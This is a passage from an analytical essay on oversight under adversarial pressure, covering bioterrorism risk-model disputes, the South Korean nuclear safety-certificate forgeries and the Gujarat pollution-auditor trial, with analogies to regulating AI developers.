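Gerald Brown and Tony Cox had both sat on the committee, so each side was defending its own earlier work.

### When the attacker reads the ranking

Brown and Cox start with an example in which experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attackers obtain the ranking and skip the top two, where they expect strong defences, and the bottom two, which probably wouldn't work. They carry out the third. The attacks the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero, and more skilled experts would have had the same problem. Less confident attackers might copy whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed. The ranking would then always be right, even if it had been drawn at random.

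The department classified its results, which somewhat weakens this example. Another example, with two targets, holds even if the defender's analysis stays secret. The attackers can carry out only one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if nobody has prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts the toll of either to 200,000. The attackers care only about succeeding, so a conventional analysis predicts plan B with certainty and devotes the whole defence to it.

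Now suppose the attackers can find out in advance whether plan B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case they carry it out. Otherwise they switch to plan A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Defending only against B saves, on average,

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives,

and splitting the defence saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives.

The conventional analysis gives the correct value for defending B, 540,000, but its value for the split, 480,000, is too low because it leaves out the cases in which the attackers switch.

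The conventional answer is right when nothing the attackers can learn would change their choice. If research could only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, B would always stay ahead and the defender should concentrate on it. Splitting the defence is also better only if the alternative is a serious threat, which with the other numbers unchanged means that plan A has more than about a 19% chance of success. For AI overseers, the corresponding test is whether a developer could learn anything about its reviewers that would change what it does, and whether the alternative would be likely to work.

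Brown and Cox's suggestion that better information for attackers may reduce the threat does not follow from their numbers. Attackers who can research both plans will strike only if one of them will work, which lowers the chance of an attack from 100% to 72%. But all of those attacks succeed, so the defender is worse off: the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% without research to 72% with it.

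Records of past attacks can mislead too. In another invented example, attacks of type A succeeded in 505 of 1,100 attempts (46%) and attacks of type B in 110 of 1,011 (11%). Type A had the higher overall rate only because the attackers had sent nearly all their elite members there. Those members succeeded in half of their type A attacks and in 10 of their 11 type B attacks, while ordinary members succeeded in 5% of type A attacks and 10% of type B. If the defender relied on the overall rates and strengthened the defences against type A, and the attackers moved to type B, each group's success rate would roughly double. A record of oversight failures could have the same defect. If developers had always sent their best lawyers to one regulator, the record would show where they had pushed hardest but might not show which overseer was easiest to influence.

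### The case for treating deliberate acts as chance

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study the reliability of computer systems, had defended probability before the bioterrorism dispute began. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) compares attacks with software bugs. A program with a bug fails every time it receives the same input in the same state, and some engineers used to argue that such "systematic" failures lay outside probability. But nobody knows when that input will arrive, so users still experience failures at uncertain times. Littlewood and Strigini argue that "deliberate", like "systematic", describes how a failure comes about. The system's owner still sees intrusions at unpredictable times, and they consider probability the right tool for describing these. By probability they mean strength of belief, which can apply to an event that happens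 only once.

They accept that intent makes some difference. Once intruders discover a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, so the argument applies best to new kinds of intrusion. For a one-off attack by a hostile government, they think extrapolating from past data is close to impossible. But even rough probabilities can be enough to show that one design is better than another over a wide range of assumptions, and an expert who writes them down gives others something definite to criticise.

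Their account of diverse defences is a good example of what probability can do here. If designers only keep two defences separate, say by housing them in different cities, the best they can hope for is that the defences fail independently. If they also force the defences to work differently, or tailor each one to be strong against whatever is most likely to get past the other, the failures can in principle be negatively correlated, as they can be when programming teams use different methods.

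For two intrusion detectors, A and B, the relationship is

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Q_A and Q_B are the detectors' average miss rates. θ_A and θ_B are the chances that A and B miss a particular attack, and they vary from attack to attack. The covariance term is positive if the detectors tend to miss the same attacks and negative if each tends to catch the attacks the other misses. The formula assumes that the two detectors' misses are independent for any given attack.

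The catch is that all these averages depend on the mix of attacks. In the table below, the figures are invented.

| Kind of attack | Share of past attacks | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 45% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Software exploits | 45% | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Stolen staff accounts | 10% | 30% | 30% | 9% |

Each detector misses about 28% of attacks overall. Independent detectors with that miss rate would both miss 7.7% of attacks, but the covariance here is −0.0455, so the joint miss rate is only 3.15%. If the attackers then notice that stolen accounts work best and use nothing else, the joint miss rate rises to 9%, nearly three times as high, although neither detector has changed.

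Littlewood and Strigini concede that attackers control the mix of attacks, and they advise buyers to measure detectors separately for each kind of attack. With those measurements, a defender can identify the worst case, 9%, without predicting which attacks will be chosen.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggests. The chance that a detector misses a given kind of attack is a fairly stable technical quantity, and Brown and Cox object only to assigning a fixed probability to the attacker's choice of attack. They agree that decision trees or game trees can represent what attackers may learn. Littlewood and Strigini's argument doesn't depend on the mix of attacks staying the same when the defences change.

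The underlying disagreement is over what a defender should do when attackers may know things the defender doesn't. If probability is strength of belief, the defender can still assign a single probability. Brown and Cox prefer to use a set of possible probabilities, because they distrust the experts who would estimate a single value. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting as evidence that experts predict decisions like the attackers' slightly less accurately than random guessing would. If that is right, it also counts against the alternatives Brown and Cox favour, which rely on experts to describe the attackers' aims and options.

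### Letting the attacker choose

The committee's least disruptive proposal kept the event tree but turned each terrorist choice from a chance event into a decision, with the terrorists taking whichever branch promised the most damage. A more ambitious proposal, which the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes, has three moves. The defender chooses investments, d, that are too large to hide. The attacker sees them and chooses an attack, a. The defender then limits the harm with a response, m, using only what the investments have made available. A government can hand out anthrax vaccine after an attack, for example, only if it bought the doses beforehand. The defender looks for the investments that achieve

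min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigated(d, a, m)].

Analysts solve this backwards. They find the best response to each attack, then the worst attack for each set of investments, and finally the investments whose worst attack does the least harm. Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, later co-developed a probabilistic version. *Intelligent adversary risk analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) adds uncertainty about how the attack goes, whether anyone detects it and what harm it does.

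Brown and Cox's two plans can illustrate the method if the attackers now see the defences and want to kill as many people as possible. Defending heavily against B leaves an expected toll of 60,000 from B and 300,000 from A, so the attackers choose A. Defending heavily against A leaves an expected toll of 600,000 from B. If the defender splits the defence between the two, the attackers' best option is B, with an expected toll of 120,000. The defender should therefore split the defence, even though these attackers do no research.

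Brown and Cox themselves recommend *robust optimisation*. The defender lists every set of attack probabilities consistent with what is known, finds the largest expected loss for each defence, and picks the defence for which that loss is smallest. In the two-plan example, the probabilities of attacks A and B are 0 and 1 if the attackers learn nothing useful, 0.4 and 0.6 if they can test plan B, and 0.3 and 0.42 if they can test both plans and prefer A when both would work. The expected deaths are as follows.

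| Defence | Attackers learn nothing useful | Attackers can test B | Attackers can test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The light defence has the smallest worst case, at 144,000 deaths. But if the attackers learn nothing, it leads to 60,000 more deaths than a heavy defence against B. Suppose the defender is sure that the attackers cannot test plan A but unsure whether they can test plan B. The heavy defence against B is then better on average if the defender thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that they can't test B. Robust optimisation does not use that estimate, which is sensible only if the estimate is worthless.

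Golany and colleagues found that a defender facing chance events does best to concentrate its budget on the priority sites where spending has the most effect, whereas a defender facing a strategic adversary does best to spread the budget to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

For example, suppose an attack on one site would do 100 units of damage, and each unit of spending there reduces this by 10. An attack on a second site would do 80, and each unit of spending there reduces this by 5. The budget is five units. If the site attacked is random, with equal odds, the defender should spend everything on the first site, for an average damage of (50 + 80)/2 = 65. A strategic attacker would respond by attacking the second site and doing 80. Spending three units on the first site and two on the second reduces the damage at each to 70, which raises the average damage from a random attack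 by 5 but lowers the most a strategic attacker can do by 10. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing a budget in proportion to risk.

### Putting probabilities on the attacker's aims

Game theory usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims, options and beliefs, and knows that the other knows its own. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua find this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides hide this information. Their adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption and has the defender model the attackers' decision using uncertain inputs.

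In their example, the defender is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all US flights. The defender scores a flight with marshals at 80 if there is no successful hijacking and 0 if there is. Without marshals, the scores are 100 and 10. An attempted hijacking succeeds 10% of the time with marshals and 80% of the time without them. The defender doesn't know how the attackers value success and failure, what they think their chances are, or whether they expect marshals, so the defender uses a range of values for each.

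A computer draws one value from every range, works out whether an attacker with those values would attempt a hijacking, and repeats this 10,000 times. The share of draws in which hijacking is the better option is used as the probability of an attempt. This is 84% for one class of attacker and 39% for another. The defender thinks the first class is four times as likely as the second, so the overall probability is 75%. The expected value is then 74 with marshals and 46 without, so the defender should put marshals on flights.

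With these values, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt exceeds about 31%. It does for both classes of attacker, so the defender did not need that much precision. This supports Littlewood and Strigini's claim that rough probabilities can be enough to choose between designs.

It is hard to decide where to stop modelling, because whether the attackers try depends partly on whether they expect marshals, which depends on what they think the defender expects of them, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua model these layers until the defender has no more information. For the last layer, they use a distribution that assumes as little as possible, then check whether the recommendation depends on it. If it does, the defender needs more intelligence before deciding.

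Their method also differs from the terrorism model in which an attack's probability is proportional to its expected value to the attacker. They object that attackers who maximise expected value would always choose the best option. In adversarial risk analysis, the probabilities express the defender's uncertainty about which option the attackers consider best.

### How well the alternatives are supported

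Most of the support for these models comes from worked examples. Parnell and colleagues demonstrate theirs with notional data, and the figures for the air marshals are illustrative. The National Research Council reports that the team behind the three-move model had built more than a hundred prototype applications since 2001. These prototypes are evidence that such models can be built, but not that they predict attacks. Adversarial risk analysis has been applied beyond airports, and according to Rios and Rios Insua, one application helps a ship owner manage the risk of piracy off Somalia.

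Some security agencies have put game theory into daily use. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a game-theoretic program to randomise their checkpoints in 2007, and the US Coast Guard later adopted a similar system for harbour patrols. Randomising makes patrols less predictable, but it is hard to establish whether it prevents attacks, because attacks on airports and harbours are so rare that years without one would be likely under almost any schedule.

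DHS reasonably objected that the committee's alternatives assume terrorists know which choices will do the most damage, when the US government itself could not always predict this after years of work on the problem. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists *expect*, which the department doubted anyone could obtain. Rios and Rios Insua reply that research on terrorism supports treating terrorists as rational, in the sense that they use limited resources where they can do significant damage with a high chance of success. That claim is weaker than the models' assumption, because people can pursue a goal sensibly and still misjudge which plan serves it best.

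The committee answered that the assumption errs on the safe side, because the defender does no worse than the model predicts if attackers pursue some other aim or choose badly. This is true of the predicted loss, but the chosen defence can still be the wrong one, as the 60,000 extra deaths in the two-plan example show.

Event trees are unreliable when attackers can observe the defences and have good alternatives, and worst-case games are unreliable when attackers are badly informed or have few options. Adversarial risk analysis can in principle handle both situations, but it needs a probability for every uncertain fact about the attackers. There has been no series of bioterror attacks against which to check whose probabilities were best, which is one reason the dispute stayed theoretical.

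### How a developer differs from a terrorist

An AI developer, like a terrorist, can adapt to the safeguards, but the two differ enough that a different model is suitable for each.

Much of what a developer does to influence overseers is lawful, and some of it is useful to them, so a model of oversight can't count every attempt at influence as an attack. Overseers also have legal powers that are of little use against terrorists, such as compelling a developer to hand over documents or fining it for hiding them. These powers let an overseer change the developer's payoffs directly, whereas most of the terrorism models only let the defender strengthen a target.

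Developers also deal with the same overseers repeatedly as they release new models. This produces data, so analysts might be able to measure how a developer's conduct changes with the stakes, which nobody can do for bioterrorism. But over several reviews the developer also learns which tests an evaluator runs and which questions a regulator tends to ask. In Brown and Cox's terms, it has been able to research every plan, and a fixed probability performs worst under those conditions.

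A developer's aims are partly public, because its revenue, release plans and positions on proposed laws often appear in filings, announcements and consultation responses. An analyst can therefore estimate what it would gain from a weaker review more confidently than what a terrorist would gain from an attack. A company also has lawyers and analysts to work out which course serves it best, so the department's doubts about assuming clever adversaries carry less weight here. The developer's knowledge of its own model's flaws is the main thing that stays hidden. In one of Rios and Rios Insua's models, the attacker has to guess the defender's secret about its vulnerabilities from the defender's moves, whereas with AI the overseers have to guess what the developer knows.

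Finally, a developer and its overseers share some interests, since the developer usually loses too if a hidden flaw causes a disaster. Many security models instead treat the contest as zero-sum, meaning that one side gains whatever the other loses. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, use that assumption to find the best defence of several sites with several kinds of resource. It is reasonable for an enemy who wants to do as much damage as possible.

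In the constructed example with three overseers, concealing a flaw cost the developer 30, and the joint miss rate was 0.375 at a mean gain of 30. Suppose the developer also expects to bear 20 of the harm that a concealed flaw would cause, through lost customers and damages. It then conceals a flaw only if the gain exceeds 50, and the joint miss rate falls to 0.198. A liability law could produce this reduction without changing the overseers, but a zero-sum model would leave it out.

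## Forged safety certificates in South Korean nuclear plants

Investigators in South Korea had many cases to count, unlike analysts of bioterrorism. From late 2012 they searched about 290,000 quality documents from the country's nuclear plants for forgeries. In the most serious case, four organisations that were supposed to check one another had let through safety cables that failed their accident tests.

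### From fuses to safety cables

Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-owned operator of all South Korea's reactors, began looking for unqualified parts in its plants in September 2012. In November the government announced the first results, which were that eight suppliers had allegedly forged some 60 quality certificates covering 7,682 parts (World Nuclear News, *Korea probes forged quality certificates*, 2012). Most of the parts were fuses, switches and cooling fans, and they turned out not to affect nuclear safety, according to *Nuclear Procurement System* (Kim, 2015), a master's thesis from Seoul National University. Two reactors shut down while workers replaced the parts.

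In April 2013, a tip-off led the authorities to investigate a more serious case, involving control cables that carry signals between a reactor's safety systems and its control room. *New component issues idle Korean reactors*, a World Nuclear News report, says that somebody had altered graphs and test results. The regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission (NSSC), ordered two reactors to shut down, kept a third closed after maintenance and refused to let a newly built fourth start up. Two more reactors under construction had the same cables. The government now expected about 77,000 megawatts of generating capacity for a summer peak demand of 79,000, and it considered rolling blackouts.

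Later that year the government announced that 100 people faced charges. They included a former chief executive of KHNP and a vice-president of its parent company, KEPCO, as World Nuclear News reported in *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. An adviser to the cable maker received a ten-year prison sentence.

### Four checks on one cable

The maker, JS Cable, had to produce cable that would keep working in the heat, pressure and radiation of an accident. A test laboratory, Saehan TEP, had to show that it would. The engineering firm KEPCO E&C had to review the test reports, and KHNP, as the buyer, had to refuse anything below standard.

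Philip Andrews-Speed of the National University of Singapore reconstructed the events in a 2020 journal article. *Nuclear corruption and the partial reform of South Korea’s nuclear mafia* (2020), published in the campaign newsletter Nuclear Monitor, quotes the article at length. In 2004 KHNP decided to buy this kind of cable from a Korean company for the first time. JS Cable won the contract although it could not yet make cable to the required specification. Saehan TEP could not simulate a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a reactor loses the water that cools its fuel, so it subcontracted that test to a Canadian company.

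The Canadians tested six samples, and one passed. JS Cable sent six more, and two passed, but without first being exposed to radiation, which the test required. KHNP then told KEPCO E&C to make the results acceptable. KEPCO E&C, Saehan TEP and JS Cable agreed to change the Canadian reports so that every sample appeared to pass. The totals match the regulator's statement that the cables had failed nine of 12 tests, as reported in *South Korea nuke plant operator honcho steps down* (Ozharovsky, 2013).

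The regulator's chairman gave the first official explanation in May 2013, telling a newspaper that one employee of the Korean laboratory had altered the result. A lone forger would fit a common-cause model fairly well, because one bad document would mislead everybody downstream. Kim, however, also describes a conspiracy between the laboratory, the supplier and the operator, which would mean that the people downstream were not misled.

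The Canadian laboratory found the flaw in the cables, but the people responsible for the other checks suppressed its finding, so the cables got through. Better tests would not have helped, just as a perfect benchmark would not stop the concealment in the worked example.

### Schedule pressure and bribes

Bribery was widespread in the industry. Andrews-Speed reports that investigations of 101 companies uncovered bribes, limits on competitive bidding, parts with no certificate and collusion to falsify test reports. For the cable contract, the evidence of collusion is stronger than the evidence of bribery. *Delay in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Due to Defective Parts*, Baek's account of the Supreme Court's ruling in KHNP's lawsuit against its suppliers, describes collusion between JS Cable and testing firms but mentions no bribe to the engineers who approved the results.

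There is more evidence on schedules, though it is indirect. Kim found that bidding for parts ran up to five weeks late while delivery dates stayed the same. KHNP had also shortened its planned maintenance periods, which left suppliers even less time. Kim took the delay figures from contract data, but the link from delay to forgery comes from a feedback model Kim built, so it is plausible but has not been measured.

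KHNP's lawsuit gives a rough idea of what a delay could cost. The company claimed about 320 billion won in extra construction costs and operating losses at two unfinished reactors where workers had to replace the cables. JS Cable's original sale was worth 5.5 billion won, according to *South Korea nuclear power* (Davis, 2014). The courts rejected the claim for delay because other defective parts had held up the same reactors. KHNP also had reason to choose a high figure, since it was suing for damages. But even a tenth of the amount it claimed would be nearly six times the price of the original cable order. Someone at KHNP who needed the reactors finished on time therefore had a motive to approve the cable even without a bribe.

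The courts recognised about 100 billion won of damage but made the suppliers and related parties pay only 13.5 billion, because the contracts capped liability at the contracts' total value. KHNP argued unsuccessfully that the cap should not cover intentional wrongdoing. In the constructed example, a developer that expected to bear some of the harm concealed fewer flaws. A cap like this one weakens that effect for the largest harms, although the prison sentences discourage concealment.

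### What 290,000 documents can show

The regulator and outside experts checked the industry's paperwork document by document. In *Application Status of Korean Equipment Qualification Accreditation Program*, Cho and Shim report the regulator's 2015 total of 2,134 forged test reports out of 289,983, or 0.7%. Kim gives slightly different totals from 2014 and breaks them down. Quality documents cover things such as a part's materials and welds, while qualification reports cover how it performs in an accident or earthquake.

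| Korean documents | Reviewed | Forged | Share forged | Unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality documents, 20 operating reactors | 21,681 | 247 | 1.1% | 408 |
| Quality documents, 3 new reactors | 109,558 | 1,178 | 1.1% | 14,746 |
| Quality documents, 5 reactors under construction | 163,696 | 800 | 0.5% | 45,678 |
| Environmental qualification reports | 501 | 33 | 6.6% | – |
| Seismic qualification reports | 2,198 | 29 | 1.3% | – |

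In total, 62 of 2,699 qualification reports were forged. *Countering counterfeit*, by the industry body World Nuclear Association, gives a total of 733 foreign qualification reports, and investigators found no forgeries among them. But the investigators had weaker methods for checking foreign documents, so this is poor evidence that foreign laboratories were more honest.

Kim's figures include 27 unidentified documents for every forged one. Nuclear Monitor cites later figures from the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety of 2,114 forged test reports and 3,408 that investigators could not verify or found unclear. If the two sets cover the same documents, investigators cleared most of the doubtful ones without finding more forgeries, and the true share of forgeries is between 0.7% and 1.9%.

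These findings don't give a beta factor, because the investigation counted only the forgeries that passed every check and reached a plant, not those that a laboratory or reviewer caught and sent back. Suppliers might have forged 1% of documents and got 70% of the forgeries through, or forged 7% and got 10% through. Either way, 0.7% of all documents would be forgeries that passed, but the checks would be far better in the second case.

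It is also unclear what counts as one failure. The forgeries announced in November 2012 involved 7,682 parts, about 60 certificates and eight suppliers. If an analyst counts parts, the failures will look very highly correlated, because each false certificate covered about 128 parts on average. Counting suppliers instead leaves only eight events, which is too few to conclude much. The cables raise the same problem, because one maker's product went into six reactors.

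Forgery was concentrated in certain kinds of document. Environmental reports, which cover the conditions under which JS Cable's samples failed, were five times as likely to be forged as seismic ones. At the 1.1% forgery rate for quality documents at operating reactors, about six of the 501 environmental reports would have been forged, but investigators found 33. The difficulty of the tests alone could explain some of this, as it does when separate programming teams all fail on the same hard inputs. But a forger also has the most reason to fake a test that the product is likely to fail, and the counts cannot separate the two explanations.

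### How common-cause data treat fraud

The US common-cause database records components that have failed or degraded in a plant, but the known failures of the Korean cables happened in a laboratory. Installed cables that would fail only in a serious accident could remain in a plant for decades without producing an event to record.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's guidance for regulators, *Regulatory oversight of Non-confirming, Counterfeit, Fraudulent and Suspect Items (NCFSI)* (2013), divides substandard items into unintentional ones, which result from random failures or errors, and intentional ones. A counterfeit item imitates a genuine product without legal right, while a fraudulent one is knowingly misrepresented, for instance by a false certificate. In 32% of the events the agency analysed, substandard items caused common-cause failures.

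That is much higher than the general alpha factor of 0.02 for a pair of components, but the two numbers measure different things. The 32% comes from events analysts selected because a substandard part caused them, and it combines honest defects with fraud, so it does not show how often fraud occurs. It does suggest that bad parts tend to fail in groups, as one would expect when a plant buys them in batches.

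The *Special Inquiry into Counterfeit, Fraudulent, and Suspect Items* (2022), by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Office of the Inspector General, found that nobody knows how common such items are in US nuclear plants. It concluded that plants usually have to report them only when the items create a substantial safety hazard or cause a reportable event. Three of the four plant operators it sampled did not track them. Industry bodies knew of about ten potential cases since 2016, while the Department of Energy, which runs its own nuclear facilities, had identified more than 100 incidents in the 2021 fiscal year alone.

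In one of the inspector general's cases, the shaft of an emergency water pump snapped soon after installation. The operator confirmed that the shaft was counterfeit but did not report it under the rule on defective parts, because its compliance manager believed the rule no longer applied once a part was in service. The separate rule on plant events would have required a report only if both pumps had failed. At another plant, about 15 temperature instruments began failing much faster than usual, and there was evidence that some had received defective parts during repairs. The operator did not report those failures either, because the safety function had never failed completely.

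These thresholds can make beta too high or too low. A record built only from event reports would include the failure of both pumps but omit the failure of one, so nearly every recorded failure would look shared. It would also omit a batch of counterfeit parts that has not yet failed, even though those parts could cause several components to fail together in an accident. The NRC maintains that the number of cases and their effect are relatively small. The inspector general replied that the commission may be underestimating both because it does not require the reports needed to measure them.

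The problem is no easier to measure in other countries. *Securing the Nuclear Supply Chain* (Hobbs, Naser and colleagues, 2024), a handbook of cases from King's College London, explains that disclosure is often limited because nuclear operations are sensitive.

### When a supervisor stays honest

Jean Tirole's economic model in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) fits the four Korean checks better than a failure rate does. It describes an organisation with an owner, a worker and a supervisor. The owner cannot see what the worker does and relies on the supervisor, who sometimes finds evidence that would cost the worker money. The supervisor can hide this evidence but cannot invent any.

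Let B be the worker's gain if the evidence stays hidden. The worker can then afford a bribe of up to B. Secret payments are awkward and risky, so each unit is worth only k to the supervisor, where k is at most 1. If the owner pays a reward r for reporting, the supervisor stays honest when

r ≥ kB.

The owner can raise the reward, make secret payments harder, or reduce what the worker gains from concealment. For example, if B is 30 and k is 0.8, the reward has to be at least 24.

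In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée studied whether a second supervisor would help. The owner in their model has a cheap internal auditor who may collude with the manager and an expensive external one who does not. Sending the external auditor some of the time can be enough to deter the internal one from colluding. They later showed that a second auditor can be useful even if both are open to bribes. The owner rewards an auditor who reports and punishes one who kept quiet, so each has a reason to report before the other does. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort similarly found that if two regulators each hold only part of the information about a company, each has less to offer in return for a bribe.

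Adding supervisors raises the total bribe needed to keep them quiet only if they act separately. Suppose that a maker gains 30 if a failed test stays hidden, that three supervisors know about it, and that the first to report receives 12. For simplicity, assume a bribe is worth its full value to whoever takes it. If the supervisors act separately, each will want at least 12 to keep quiet, so the maker would have to pay at least 36, which is more than it gains. If they bargain as a group, they give up only one reward, because only one of them could have collected it, so the maker can pay the group 12 and keep 18.

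A group like this must also stop its members from taking the reward anyway. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews the conditions under which collusion lasts: a small group whose members deal with one another repeatedly, high stakes, barriers to newcomers, a way to detect and punish defectors, and weak outside monitoring.

The Korean industry nearly met all of these conditions. KHNP and KEPCO E&C each had a monopoly in their field and belonged to the same corporate group, and Andrews-Speed says KHNP had undue influence over the reviewer. Kim found that suppliers pressed KHNP to keep its registration requirements strict, which kept competitors out. The nuclear safety law did not cover standards for parts and equipment until it was amended in 2014, so until then KHNP itself was responsible for supervising the supply chain.

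KHNP was in the position of the owner in Tirole's model, as the customer for whom everyone else was checking. But Tirole's owner wants to know the truth, and KHNP wanted the cable to pass. An engineer at KEPCO E&C who reported the failure would have defied the company that had just asked for an acceptable result. The reward for honesty was probably negative, in which case the condition fails even if nobody offers a bribe.

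The number of laboratories mattered too, but in an unexpected direction. About 2,500 bodies were qualified to verify quality documents, and Kim argues that fierce competition among them gave suppliers power over their certifiers. Several overseers make concealment harder if a product needs approval from all of them. They make it easier if the supplier can choose which one to use. Suppose that one laboratory in a hundred would falsify a result. A product that needs approval from three laboratories chosen at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of meeting three dishonest ones. A supplier free to approach 50 laboratories in turn has a 39% chance of finding at least one. (How suppliers pay their certifiers also matters, and an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat tested it directly.)

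Kim found that having too few laboratories also slowed verification and added to the time pressure on suppliers, because ordinary commercial parts had to queue for the only Korean body that could certify them for nuclear use.

### The reforms

One reform has laboratories send their results directly to the utility, so that suppliers cannot alter them on the way. This would help against forgeries like those of 2012, but it would not have kept out the cables, because the utility, KHNP, knew that the samples had failed. Sending the Canadian test results to the regulator at the same time would have been a better remedy, since the regulator was not trying to complete a reactor.

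A second reform made accreditation compulsory for laboratories that qualify safety equipment. By August 2020, 34 organisations were accredited, according to Cho and Shim. Of these, 25 could do seismic analysis but only two could run loss-of-coolant tests, so there was still nearly as great a shortage of test laboratories as when JS Cable's samples went to Canada. Annual inspections found 262 departures from the rules between 2016 and 2019, more than half in quality-assurance programmes. A complete check of qualification reports in 2017 found no forgeries. This is the best evidence that the reforms worked, but it covers only the kind of fraud that everyone was looking for by then.

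An inspection after the cable scandal found that six certifiers had skipped required double testing and fabricated results, even though the state had designated them, as Eco-Business reported in *Audit finds fake certificates for parts in nuclear plants*. More recently, KHNP's own audit data listed 718 counterfeit bearings at four plants, in a grade directly linked to nuclear safety, according to Asia Economy's *One in Four KHNP Nuclear Plant Bearings Found to Be Counterfeit*. Suppliers may have moved from forging reports to faking parts once reports became riskier to forge, just as the developer in the worked example switched channels. The bearings could equally be an unrelated fraud that inspectors had not looked for.

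The third reform acts on Tirole's r. The regulator has paid rewards for reporting violations since 2014, and NSSC (2025) counted 45 reports that year. In 2019, 14 people shared 48 million won, or about 3.4 million each, less than a thousandth of the value of JS Cable's first sale. One person can receive at most 1 billion won, which might well exceed the profit on such a sale but is a small fraction of the 320 billion that KHNP claimed for delay. The theory is incomplete here, however, because somebody exposed the cable fraud without being paid for it, a year before the rewards began.

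### Prediction, incentives and rival models

Data available before September 2012 would have been almost useless for predicting the forgeries. US regulators had warned about counterfeit parts since the 1980s, but Korea had not treated them as a significant issue, so there was no Korean rate to extrapolate. Safety problems had been rare since the 1990s, and Kim suggests that this good record contributed to the forgeries because quality control slackened. Ordinary reliability figures would not have helped either, because they describe cable that has actually passed its tests.

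Even the record of chance failures was unreliable. In February 2012 the Kori-1 reactor lost all power for nearly 12 minutes. A mistake during a test cut the supply, one emergency generator failed to start, the other was under maintenance, and neither outside transformer was available. Engineers use common-cause models to anticipate this sort of event. The plant manager did not report it for more than a month because, he explained, he feared it would damage public confidence and the plant's standing with its head office.

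The order of events is good evidence that the checks on the cables failed together in response to incentives. The samples failed, KHNP asked for acceptable results, and three organisations then changed the reports. If the remaining checks had failed by chance, their failure would not have depended on the samples failing first. Which incentive mattered most is less clear. The sums at stake suggest that KHNP cared more about its schedule than about the cable contract. Comparing rushed and unrushed purchases would give much better evidence, but the published counts do not allow it.

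An attacker–defender model would have fit this case poorly, since nobody wanted the cables to fail in an accident. An inspection game describes the maker's temptation to cheat but assumes an inspector who wants to catch cheating. The collusion models fit better. In 2004 an analyst could have seen that the buyer would suffer from a delay, that it had power over the reviewer, and that no outsider received the test results. Those facts suggest a risk of collusion in difficult tests on parts that could delay a reactor, and the cable tests fit that description. They do not give a probability, and the relevant facts are easier to pick out now than they would have been then.

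Common-cause analysis was still useful after the first forgery was discovered. A shared supplier is an ordinary coupling factor, and investigators identified all six reactors by tracing JS Cable's product from plant to plant.

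## The Gujarat experiment on who pays pollution auditors

South Korean suppliers could choose which laboratory certified their parts, but nobody ran an experiment to measure how much that mattered. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. They worked with the state regulator to change who chose and paid the auditors of some plants, then sent other inspectors to repeat the measurements.

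### Readings just below the limit

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, each plant hired an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air emissions and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

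Technical staff from engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks. For airborne particles at plants under the existing system, auditors reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit and 7% above it. In the backchecks, 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

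Unlike the auditors' readings, the backchecks did not bunch just below the limit. They would have if plants had been aiming to comply as cheaply as possible, or if the government had set the limit to suit the plants. A reading slightly under the limit was convenient to invent because it showed compliance without being conspicuous.

### The trial

The trial covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to this kind of audit. A new system applied to 233 of them in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Backcheckers repeated a random 20% of the readings, and auditors knew the rate in advance but not which readings would be checked. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received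 35,000.

Late in the second year, backcheckers visited plants under both systems. The table covers all the pollutants. Its last row can be derived from the other rows if auditors rarely reported a compliant reading as a violation.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, by backcheck | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, by audit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| False reports of compliance, as a share of all readings | 28.8% | 5.4% |
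| Share of violations that auditors missed | 65% | 14% |

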